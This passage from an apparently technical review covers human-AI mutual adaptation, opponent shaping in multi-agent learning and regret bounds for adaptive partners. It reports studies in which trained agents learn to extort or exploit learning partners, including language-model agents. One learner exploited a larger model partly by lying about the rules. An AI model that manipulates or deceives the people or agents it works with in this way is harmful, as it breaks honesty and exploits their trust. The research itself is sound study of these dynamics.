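- Nothing guarantees that they settle. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, ran a pilot with 30 people in which the robot assumed that its partner remembered only one step. In 23% of cases the person and the robot kept switching back and forth, like two pedestrians trying to pass.
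- They may change for reasons unrelated to reward. Newman and colleagues point out that sorting dishes by material is as valid as sorting them by size. A person can move from one to the other without gaining anything that an agent could have predicted from the task.

A change in the person's preferences can affect the agent's goal as well as its predictions. If the agent's job is to load the dishwasher the way the person likes, a new preference changes the reward function, so an action that was correct last week can now be a mistake.

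### Who gives way

Nikolaidis and colleagues represent a person's willingness to follow a robot with a single number, the adaptability α. When the two follow different plans, the person switches to the robot's plan at the next step with probability α, so someone with α = 0 never switches and someone with α = 1 switches at once. The model assumes the person has a bounded memory, so their choice depends only on the last few steps (three in the main experiments).

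The robot does not know α at first and learns it by disagreeing with the person. Suppose it considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. Each time the person refuses to follow, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After two refusals, the probability that α = 0 has risen from 20% to 53%, ignoring a small allowance for random moves. If the robot concludes that the person will not adapt, it adopts the person's plan.

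In the first experiment, online participants and a simulated robot carried a table through a door. The robot preferred to face the door, which gave its sensor a clear view, and the researchers kept only participants who initially preferred the opposite. The table did not move if the two tried to turn it in different directions. Among people who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 57% ended up using its plan, compared with 26% after cross-training, in which person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. The full experiment had 69 participants, including a third group whose robot never gave way.

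A second experiment had 43 people do two rounds of the same task, with the robot's belief about α reset in between. Everyone who adapted in the first round adapted again in the second. Of those who had not adapted, only 13% did so in the second round, even though their trust in the robot had risen. This suggests that how a person reacts is fairly stable within one task.

People's willingness to adapt was less stable across tasks. Another 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where the two had to choose opposite sides. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% also refused in the hallway, but only 50% of those who had adapted with the table adapted again. Behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variation in the second.

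The participants' explanations suggest that adaptability is not only a personal trait. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The robot had given way to people who did this in the first task, so they had partly learned from it to be stubborn in the hallway. Others cited a social norm about walking on the right. In the two-level model, a designer could treat the expectation that the robot will yield as part of z, or say that the first task changed f_p. Either way, an agent that gives in to be helpful may make its partner less flexible later.

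### When both partners adapt

People can also make up for an agent that does not adapt. Li, Ni and colleagues, in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, studied this in Team Space Fortress, a game in which two players try to destroy a fortress. The bait draws the fortress's fire, which opens a gap in its shield, and the shooter fires through the gap. The score is the number of times they destroy the fortress in one minute.

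The study began with squads of two human baits and two human shooters, who exchanged partners halfway through. Independent judges compared each player's movements before and after the exchange. Players who changed how they played with a new partner tended to be in better teams. This is only a correlation, and skilled players may also find it easier to vary their play.

Li and colleagues then built an agent with a library of 11 shooter policies and 13 bait policies. It finds the policy for the person's role that is closest to their recent moves, then plays the policy that works best with it. To test whether such matching is useful, they paired people with agents that did not adapt. Teams scored higher the more closely the human shooter played like the agent's ideal partner, and this similarity explained about 70% of the variation in scores.

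The main experiment recruited 134 people for 15 one-minute games, and 71 provided usable data. One group played with the adaptive agent and another with a single fixed policy. A third group played with a randomly chosen policy in each game, which in effect gave them a new partner each minute. For human shooters, the adaptive agent did 42% better than the random policies over the last ten games. It also did better than the fixed policy in games 6 to 8, but people with the fixed policy had caught up by the end, and the two groups did not differ significantly overall. Li and colleagues conclude that people had learned to play with their particular agent, since the group with random policies had as much practice at the game but no steady partner.

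For human baits, the three groups did not differ significantly. The agent classified most baits as the same type and chose the same shooter policy 90% of the time, so it had little to adapt to. The usual comparison between adaptive and fixed agents can therefore give different results early and late, because an early comparison measures how quickly the agent adjusts to a stranger, while a later one also reflects how well the person has adjusted to the agent.

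### Reacting to an AI and to a person

People may also follow a different f_p depending on who they believe their partner is. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) compared how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI and with another person. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other earns nothing. After every round, the game continues with probability 0.8.

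The 234 participants each played seven such games, most of them with GPT-5.2, a large language model from OpenAI. In the comparison between partners, 54 people could chat with the AI before every round and another 54 could chat with each other. Anwar and Georgalos then estimated which of six simple strategies best fitted people's choices.

| Strategy | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
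| Tit-for-tat | 40% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 15% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the first defection, then always defect | 28% | 12% |
| Always defect | 5% | 6% |

People appear more likely to play tit-for-tat with other people and more likely to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The first difference is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the second is less certain (p = 0.062).

These estimates need caution, as Anwar and Georgalos point out, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce identical moves until someone defects. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish them, and these made up 16% of rounds with the AI and 29% with people. An agent playing the game has the same problem, since it can learn little from a long run of mutual cooperation about how its partner would react to a defection. The two groups also played in different laboratories, and people had 120 seconds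 to chat with the AI but 40 with each other.

How people could communicate with their partner mattered more than the partner's identity. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds, and the play of about 40% of them fit the strategy "always defect". One conversation before each game raised cooperation to 84% and nearly eliminated that strategy. What we know about people in general therefore depends on the conditions in which they were observed. A model of human partners based on games between people who couldn't chat could be a poor starting point for an AI that talks.

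### Change over weeks

Slow drift is harder to study than a person's first reactions. *Out of sync* (2026), a study of people who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks, cites evidence that trust in such teammates often declines as experience corrects early overestimates. It adds that earlier research on revised expectations covered only a single collaboration, so it was unclear whether the changes build up from one session to the next.

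The agent may cause some of the drift itself. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that repeated AI advice may erode the independent knowledge that made a person useful to the team. It found only seven works in which people and AI adapted to each other, and calls for tests that pair the same partners repeatedly.

Slow drift is hard to detect in short experiments. Li and colleagues' players had 15 games with their agent, and Anwar and Georgalos's sessions lasted less than 40 minutes. At the drift rate in the corridor illustration, a person's habit would typically move by about 0.4 over 15 interactions, while two strangers typically differ by about 1.4. A person would take about 200 interactions to drift that far from their earlier self.

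## Can an agent shape a partner who is learning?

If a partner's drift is partly a reaction to the agent, an agent that can predict the reaction can also steer it. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to manipulate the other player's learning, and so its later behaviour. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea with the LOLA method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

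### Looking one learning step ahead

Let θ¹ be the numbers that set the agent's policy and θ² those that set the partner's, with expected returns V¹ and V². An ordinary learner moves in the direction that would raise its return if the other player stayed the same:

θ¹ becomes θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹

Here ∇₁V¹ is the gradient, which lists how fast V¹ changes with each number in θ¹, and δ is the step size. Foerster and colleagues call this a naive learner. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is naive and is about to take the step Δθ² = η ∇₂V², where η is the partner's step size. It therefore tries to raise its return after that step, which for small steps is approximately

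V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

The agent then differentiates this expression with respect to θ¹. The first part gives the ordinary gradient. The second part adds something new because Δθ² depends on θ¹: what the partner learns depends on how the agent plays. LOLA differentiates through Δθ² and treats ∇₂V¹ as a constant, which gives the update

θ¹ becomes θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

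In the added term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much the agent would gain from each possible change in the partner. The second derivatives ∇₁∇₂V² measure how a change in the agent would redirect the partner's learning. Their product pushes the agent towards behaviour that teaches the partner to do what helps the agent.

### One update in the corridor

In the corridor, the agent keeps left with probability q and the partner with probability p, and both earn V = 1 − p − q + 2pq. The agent's ordinary gradient is 2p − 1, the partner's is 2q − 1, and the second derivative is 2. A LOLA agent therefore moves q in the direction

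(2p − 1) + 2η(2q − 1)

Suppose q = 0.8, p = 0.4 and both step sizes are 0.25. The partner slightly favours the right and learns naively.

| | Without the shaping term | With the shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for q | −0.2 | −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 |
| q after one update | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| p after one update | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Chance of passing after one update | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Chance of passing after two updates | 59.6% | 68.3% |

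The naive agent starts to give way just as the partner starts to move left. The LOLA agent instead commits more firmly to the left, which gives the partner a stronger reason to move there. The benefit appears mainly after the second update, because the partner has to experience the agent's new behaviour before learning from it.

### Tit-for-tat

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. In a single round, the agent can't affect what its partner learns, because defecting earns the partner exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the agent does. The term LOLA adds is therefore zero. When the game repeats and players can respond to the previous round, the agent can make cooperation worthwhile for its partner by cooperating in return.

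In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive pairs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised that tit-for-tat emerged without anyone programming it.

These agents could calculate exact gradients from both players' policies. In the Coin Game, the agents had to estimate gradients from play. Two players collect coloured coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

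When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. In the corridor, suppose one player keeps left 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each assumes that the other learns with η = 0.75. For the first player, the ordinary gradient is −0.6 and the shaping term is +0.9, so it keeps left more often. By the same reasoning, the second player keeps right more often, and they end up blocking each other at every encounter.

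### Longer chains of learning

LOLA models one update ahead. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a chain of updates by both players. Its method, Meta-MAPG, is designed to find a starting policy that will do well as both players learn from each other. The gradient has three parts, which account for the starting policy's effect on the first games, on the agent's own later policies, and on the partner's later policies.

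Kim and colleagues use a game to show why the last part matters. Each player picks a number, the agent earns the product of the two, and the opponent loses the same amount. Suppose the opponent starts at 1 and both players update their numbers once, with a step size of 0.5. An agent that starts at 0 earns 0.5 after the update. If the agent improves its starting number while ignoring its effect on the opponent's learning, it settles on a starting number of 2, the opponent moves to 0, and the agent earns nothing. If it takes that effect into account, it settles on 0.75 and earns 0.78.

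In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Meta-MAPG earned a total reward of 13.8 over the chain of updates, compared with 6.1 for a version without the part that accounts for the partner's learning. It did this by cooperating at first and then taking advantage of the partner's growing cooperation. Training required the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, but after training the agent needed only its own observations and rewards.

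*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) does not use the partner's gradients. It treats the whole learning process as a second game played above the first, in which each move is a complete episode of the ordinary game. The agent chooses a policy for the episode and collects its return, and the partner then updates by whatever rule it uses. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good strategy for the second game because the partner's learning is part of that game's dynamics.

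With 100 episodes per higher game, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. M-FOS did better than it would have under mutual cooperation, and the learner did worse than it would have under mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched between defecting and extorting. In extortion, a player makes cooperation the other's best option but keeps most of the benefit. Two M-FOS agents trained together averaged −1.01, close to full cooperation, but Lu and colleagues had to start training against naive learners and introduce the second M-FOS agent gradually. Shaping therefore led to exploitation or reciprocity depending on who the agent trained with, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also points out.

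### Shaping among language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to play simple repeated games. One copy updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. It could therefore learn how its play in one episode changed the other model's behaviour in the next.

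In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each per round. A shaper earned 3.96, while its partner earned 0.10. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce this effect.

The same method helped both players in the stag hunt. Hunting a stag gives the highest reward but requires both players, while hunting a hare is safe but gives a smaller reward. Two ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players consistently hunted stags and earned about 3.96. The shaper had nothing to gain from exploiting its partner in this game, and it taught the partner the better convention.

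Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedy, even those that had been fairly cooperative before training. Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average action in that situation. If A¹ is the agent's advantage and A² the partner's, the weight on the agent's action at time t is

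A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ (over earlier k) γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

Here β sets the strength of shaping, and γ reduces the weight of distant times. The update builds in reciprocity because training reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has done well recently (the sum is positive) and discourages them when it has done badly (the sum is negative).

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment averaged a reward of 2.96 per round, compared with 1.0 without the added term. When Piche and colleagues froze the trained agent and trained a new learner against it, the learner found that cooperating brought the highest reward. A learner trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, instead learned to exploit that model, sometimes by lying about the rules. But two of eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play.

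### Cooperation from guessing who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that cooperation does not require special mechanisms for shaping a partner's learning. They trained recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the game so far, to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating on the opening move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced.

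The agents learned to cooperate with each other. To test whether guessing the partner's identity mattered, Weis and colleagues removed the need to guess, either by telling the agent who its partner was or by taking out the fixed strategies. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

Further experiments support a three-step explanation. First, an agent trained only on the fixed strategies learned to recognise its partner and find a good response within a single game, without changing its network weights. A new agent trained against this fast-adapting agent then learned to extort it. Finally, when two extorting agents were trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. This last step was less reliable with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, whose agents sometimes fell back into defection.

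This result involves a different kind of learner from LOLA's partner, which changes its parameters between games. The quick adapter uses its memory to change its behaviour within one game. People also adjust within a single interaction, so the adapter resembles them more closely in this respect. But it adjusts only to increase its reward, and it learned to do so over hundreds of thousands of training games.

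A newer method, DUOS, also does not need access to the partner's policy or parameters. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use a neural network as the agent's learning rule. They train this network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, mostly against copies of itself and naive learners, to maximise the agent's return over the whole lifetime. Once trained, the rule takes as input only the moves in past matches and the agent's own policy, rewards and payoff table. DUOS ranked first on average in tournaments that included shaping methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters.

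| Method | What it assumes about the partner | What it needs in training | What it needs with a new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | One naive gradient step | The partner's parameters and payoffs, or estimates | The same, because it keeps learning |
| Meta-MAPG | A chain of naive gradient steps | The partner's parameters, or estimates | Its own observations and rewards |
| M-FOS | No particular learning rule | Many complete learning histories | Both policies in simple games, past play and both players' rewards in the Coin Game |
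| Advantage Alignment | Better actions are more likely | The partner's advantages | Its own observations |
| Mixed training, Weis and colleagues | No particular learning rule | Learning agents and varied fixed strategies | The history of the current game |
| DUOS | No particular learning rule | Simulated lifetimes with learners | Moves, its own rewards and its own payoff table |

### Does shaping fit people?

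The methods at the bottom of the table need much less information about a new partner than LOLA does. But all these experiments used programs as partners, and people differ from those programs in ways that matter for shaping.

Shaping works only on changes in the partner that follow from the agent's behaviour. In terms of Parekh and Losey's model, it works through the rule f_p, so it can fail when f_p changes or a new person arrives.

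An agent that wrongly expects its partner to react can do worse than one that ignores the partner's learning. In the corridor example with q = 0.8 and η = 0.25, suppose the partner stays at p = 0.4 whatever the agent does. An ordinary learner moves to the right and eventually passes 60% of the time. The LOLA agent keeps moving left because it expects the partner to follow, and eventually passes only 40% of the time.

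Another obstacle is the amount of experience these agents need. Weis and colleagues' model-based agents used 200,000 games for pretraining and another 600,000 afterwards, far more than a person could play. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) note in *CooT* that adjusting an agent's weights to each new partner often takes thousands or even millions of recorded games. A designer can do the lengthy training in simulation, as Lee and colleagues do, but the agent's success with a person then depends on how closely that person resembles the simulated learners it was trained to shape.

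Much of this research also addresses conflicts of interest that do not arise in cooperative tasks. Kim and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG on a simulated two-legged running robot, with each leg controlled by a different agent and both agents receiving the same reward. The partner had learned to run the wrong way and had to relearn. Taking the partner's learning into account made little difference. Kim and colleagues explain that a partner with the same reward already changes in ways that benefit the agent. Lu and colleagues cite similar evidence from a simplified, fully cooperative Coin Game, in which both Meta-MAPG and a later version of LOLA failed to achieve significant results.

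One of the games that Piche and colleagues designed shows the same contrast. Two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth more to one of them. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 each when paired together, while Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6. Against a greedy partner, the sum-maximising agents earned 17.5 and the Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2. Shaping helped protect agents against exploitation, but that protection matters less when a person and an agent share a goal.

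### What carries over to human partners

Shaping can still be useful when rewards are shared, because partners can settle on a poor convention, as the ordinary learners did in the stag hunt. The basic idea of shaping does not depend on gradients. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, prove that a shaping term exists whenever the partner's internal state changes by a differentiable rule that depends on the agent's behaviour. That state is the partner's parameters in LOLA and, in their own method, other players' beliefs about the agent's hidden role. A cooperative agent can shape those beliefs to make its role easier to recognise.

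Parekh and Losey's rule f_p has the same structure, with the person's strategy as the state. In the study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a robot that gave way made some people more stubborn later. An agent can therefore affect its partner's future behaviour even if its designer didn't intend it to.

Whether an agent should give up reward now to change its partner's behaviour depends on how long they will work together. In the corridor example so far, both sides were equally good, so an agent that could change sides at once would have done best by joining the partner on the right. Suppose instead that passing on the left earns 1 and passing on the right earns 0.8. The partner again starts at p = 0.4 and learns naively with a step size of 0.25.

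| Encounters | Total if the agent always keeps left | Total if it always keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.72 |

Insisting on the left is the better choice only if the partner responds to the agent and stays for at least three encounters. Otherwise, the agent should keep right. To make this choice with a person, the agent needs an estimate of how that person reacts. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) belongs to a line of work in which agents learn this reaction as latent dynamics. This work also raises the question of when influence becomes manipulation.

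## Can any agent cooperate with every adaptive partner?

An agent can steer a partner only if it can learn how that partner reacts. Shaping methods make assumptions about the reaction, for example that the partner takes naive gradient steps or resembles simulated learners. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that an agent cannot manage without such assumptions. For every learning algorithm, they construct a partner who would cooperate well with some simple fixed behaviour, but with whom the algorithm does worse than that behaviour indefinitely. Later work looks for assumptions that make learning possible but are weak enough to fit real partners.

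### Two kinds of regret

Loftin and Oliehoek study a game that an agent and a partner repeat forever. The agent knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy. Let V(π, φ) be the agent's long-run average payoff when it follows strategy π and its partner follows φ, and let E be a list of alternatives such as "always keep left". The agent's adaptive regret is

max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

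The first term is what the agent would have earned by following the best alternative from the start, with the partner reacting to that alternative. External regret, the more common measure, uses the same alternatives but assumes that the partner would have made the same moves.

Suppose a partner in the corridor always copies the agent's previous side, and the agent alternates between left and right. After the first encounter, they block each other every time. Half of the partner's recorded moves are to the left, so "always left" would have matched half of them, and the external regret is 0.5. But if the agent had kept left, the partner would have kept left too, so the adaptive regret is 1.

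The choice of regret measure affects what agents learn. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 0.6 per round and mutual defection 0.2. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, yet their external regret keeps growing, because it is calculated as if a defector's partner would have gone on cooperating. Players who minimise external regret end up defecting. With a measure that includes the partner's reactions, tit-for-tat has almost no regret per round.

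### A mistake the agent cannot undo

Some partners make low adaptive regret impossible, as in the following game from Loftin and Oliehoek. The numbers are the agent's payoffs.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One type of partner plays 1 as long as the agent does, but switches to 3 forever if the agent ever plays 2. The other plays 2 as long as the agent does, but switches to 3 forever if the agent ever plays 1. Game theorists call these grim-trigger strategies.

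A fixed action earns 2 with the matching type and 1 with the other. No strategy earns 2 with both, because the agent's first move sets off one of the two triggers. If the agent opens with action 1 with probability x, it can average at most 1 + x with the first type and 2 − x with the second. The highest average it can guarantee against either type is 1.5, at x = 0.5, which leaves an adaptive regret of 0.5.

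Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge that partners who share a goal seem unlikely to punish each other permanently. But they think a partner might reasonably retreat to a safe strategy if the agent behaves unexpectedly at the start. Their main result does not depend on such partners.

### Partners who forgive

A flexible partner is one whom the agent can evaluate in a trial of fixed length. For each alternative e there is a long-run payoff μ, and whatever happened before the trial,

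expected |average payoff over s stages of e − μ| ≤ c · s^(−r)

The constants c and r are the same for every history, and r must exceed 1/4. If 50 encounters on the left are enough to judge that side on the first day, 50 are still enough after a year. An older method, the strategic experts algorithm, guarantees no adaptive regret with flexible partners. Grim-trigger partners are not flexible, because μ depends on whether the agent has already set off the trigger.

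Many ordinary learners are not flexible either. A partner who uses fictitious play responds to the average of all the agent's past moves. Suppose that in the game above the agent plays action 1 for 1,000 stages and then tries action 2 for 500. The average still favours action 1, so the agent earns 0 throughout the trial, although action 2 would earn 2 per stage in the long run. The partner changes only after about 1,000 stages of action 2, or about 10,000 if the agent had first played action 1 for 10,000. The necessary trial length therefore grows in direct proportion to the length of the history. Another older algorithm allows it to grow, but only more slowly than the fourth root of that length.

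Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if

V(e, φ | h) = μ for every history h

In other words, if the agent commits to e from now on, its long-run average does not depend on its earlier actions. An open-ended partner eventually recovers from any mistake the agent makes, but there is no limit on how long this can take. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is a fictitious player in any fully cooperative game with finitely many actions, provided the alternatives are fixed actions.

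### The impossibility theorem

The theorem uses the corridor game with N lanes instead of two sides, and the alternatives are the N fixed lanes. For N of at least 3, any learning algorithm and any δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N, there is an open-ended partner with whom

adaptive regret ≥ ½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

The number δ can be as small as one likes. As it approaches 0, the bound approaches about 0.06 for three lanes and 0.32 for ten, and this limit rises toward 0.5 as the number of lanes grows. For an ordinary two-sided corridor the formula would give zero, so the theorem leaves that case open.

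The proof depends on how long the agent keeps exploring. Suppose first that the agent always settles on one lane eventually. The partner chooses lanes at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner rewards only the lane the agent was least likely to settle on, by moving there whenever the agent has just used it. Otherwise the partner keeps choosing at random. With ten lanes, the agent settles on the rewarded lane at most 10% of the time. If it settles on any other lane, it passes in one encounter out of ten. Its average score is therefore at most about 0.2, while staying in the rewarded lane would have scored 1.

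Suppose the agent never stops exploring. The partner knows the algorithm and can calculate how long the agent is likely to stay in its current lane. The partner chooses at random for slightly longer than that, and starts to match the agent only if the agent is still there. If the agent plans to try a lane for 20 encounters, the partner requires 21, and if the agent extends its trials to 1,000, the partner requires 1,001. The agent almost always leaves too early and earns about 0.1 on average, although it would have earned 1 by staying in any lane.

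An agent can also settle in some runs and explore forever in others. If it explores forever with probability γ, one of the two partners still causes a regret of at least x − γ or γx, where x = (N − 2)/N − δ. With ten lanes, these bounds are equal at γ ≈ 0.44, where both are about 0.36. The formula in the theorem is a simpler, slightly weaker version of this result.

Loftin and Oliehoek also define a regret that ignores early mistakes. It compares the agent only with what each alternative could still earn after the worst possible start. For open-ended partners, the two measures of regret are equal, so the same bound applies.

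### What this means for human partners

For each algorithm, the theorem guarantees a bad partner built with full knowledge of that algorithm. This doesn't imply that people are impossible to cooperate with. No single partner defeats every algorithm, since an agent that happened to stay in the right lane would do well. In a shared task, the partner also has no reason to behave this way, because it too fails 90% of the time while it chooses among ten lanes at random. The proof does not include the partner's own payoff.

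The bound also applies to averages over an infinite game, but people give an agent few interactions. If the agent might either settle or explore forever, the partner's strategy may be one that no computer program can carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could avoid regret with every open-ended partner that is also a program.

A milder version of the problem is more plausible. A person who relies on long experience, as a fictitious player does, reacts more slowly the longer the relationship has lasted. An agent that tests every new idea for the same number of days may then reject good ones before the person has had time to respond.

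### Assumptions that make learning possible

One remedy is to limit the partner's memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines a partner with memory m as one that follows a fixed rule depending only on the agent's last m policies. After repeating a policy m times, the agent sees the partner's settled response, so the partner cannot keep requiring longer commitments.

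Limiting the partner's memory to recent rounds is not enough if that memory includes its own moves. The grim-trigger partner can keep playing 3 forever by looking back only one round, since it can play 3 whenever it played 3 last time. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that memory fades. Given the last L rounds, earlier events can change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly memory fades. With γ = 0.5 and L = 4, that is about 3%. If both the partner and the alternative strategies have fading memory, and the alternatives change slowly over time, the average regret can approach zero. The most general algorithm needs a solver for a difficult optimisation problem. A more practical one also requires the partner to change slowly.

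Hawkins and colleagues found that people's word use is consistent with giving old evidence less weight, which fits fading memory. Fading memory describes a person who holds a grudge less well.

Limiting the partner's memory also does not help if the way they react keeps changing. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that if the response rule can change arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes an agent needs can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the partner ignores the agent's past policies. If the rule is fixed, the partner's memory is bounded and similar policies get similar responses, they show that regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. In Parekh and Losey's model, an agent can therefore learn a fixed f_p under suitable conditions, but has no such guarantee if f_p changes without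 limit.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting the partner's reasons for adapting instead, which they call rational adaptation, and they describe two versions. In the first, the partner has beliefs about the agent and chooses the simplest of the strategies that do best given those beliefs. A partner who is certain that the agent will always play 1 would always play 1 too, since a grim trigger earns no more and is more complicated. If the partner considers both actions equally likely, a strategy that adapts can still be rational.

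The second version is a cognitive hierarchy, or level-k reasoning. Level-0 players follow fixed strategies, level-1 players adapt to level-0 players, and level-2 players take into account that their partners adapt. Limiting k excludes partners whose behaviour would not make sense against any plausible agent. Loftin and Oliehoek left the search for algorithms with guarantees under either version to future work.

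### Rational partners with private handshakes

An agent needs to know a group's conventions even when the group's members are rational. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) examines whether one agent could learn to cooperate with every "socially intelligent" partner, meaning one that has low external regret with anyone and reaches good outcomes with other such partners. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* that these two properties are not enough.

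One counterexample is a group whose members identify themselves through a sequence of opening moves. If there are ten possible actions and the sequence is three moves long, a stranger has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it. After a wrong sequence, the members stop cooperating and protect their own payoffs.

Loftin and colleagues propose that the agent first observe members of the partner's group playing together. It then imitates them long enough to get through the opening and reach a good outcome, and commits to a strategy that gives a rational partner no reason to accept a worse one. This needs much less data than imitating members for the whole game, because the partner learns to adapt to the agent's strategy. But the agent still needs records from the right group. Another approach is to prevent private handshakes from forming in training.

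### Training one level at a time

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) builds a cognitive hierarchy into training. Its version of Overcooked has three salads. Each needs one ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen, so neither chef can make one alone. The chefs cannot talk, and they have 40 time steps to deliver any one salad. A round is five such episodes with the same partner.

The formal model is an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. In an ordinary partially observable process, the agent cannot see the whole state and keeps a belief about it. An I-POMDP adds the partner's mind to the state:

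interactive state at level l = (state of the kitchen, model of the partner at level l − 1)

A model of the partner consists of the partner's belief and the policy that follows from it. A level-0 agent considers only the kitchen. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 partner it faces. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 partners, who have beliefs about that agent.

Exact calculation with these nested beliefs is intractable. NestRL replaces it with training in stages:

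1. Biswas and colleagues program three level-0 chefs by hand. Each makes one particular salad and ignores its partner.
2. They train level-1 partners with these three chefs. A level-1 partner is not told which chef it has met, so it has to find out and adapt.
3. They freeze ten level-1 partners and train the level-2 agent with them. A recurrent network compresses the history of the round into a short vector, which takes the place of an explicit belief.

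Unlike the frozen partners in the pools of Strouse and colleagues, the frozen partners at the third stage are adaptive. Their network weights stay the same, but their behaviour depends on what the agent does.

### Success with unseen adaptive partners

Biswas and colleagues tested the agents with ten other level-1 partners, trained from different random starting points. They compared agents trained only with level-0 chefs (original training) to agents trained with level-1 partners (nested training). They repeated the comparison for six architectures to separate the effect of training from that of network design.

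| Architecture | How it handles the partner | Original training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | Compresses the history into a vector | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | Learns to identify its training partners | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Relies on memory alone | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts the partner's observations and actions | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | Same as LIAM, but keeps its memory between episodes | 35% | 92% |
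| LILI | Infers a latent strategy from the last episode | 44% | 68% |

Every architecture improved with nested training, and three of the others then scored higher than NestRL's own. The gain therefore comes from the training regime, not from Biswas and colleagues' network. Comparisons between rows are less exact than those within a row, because each architecture was paired with level-1 partners of its own kind.

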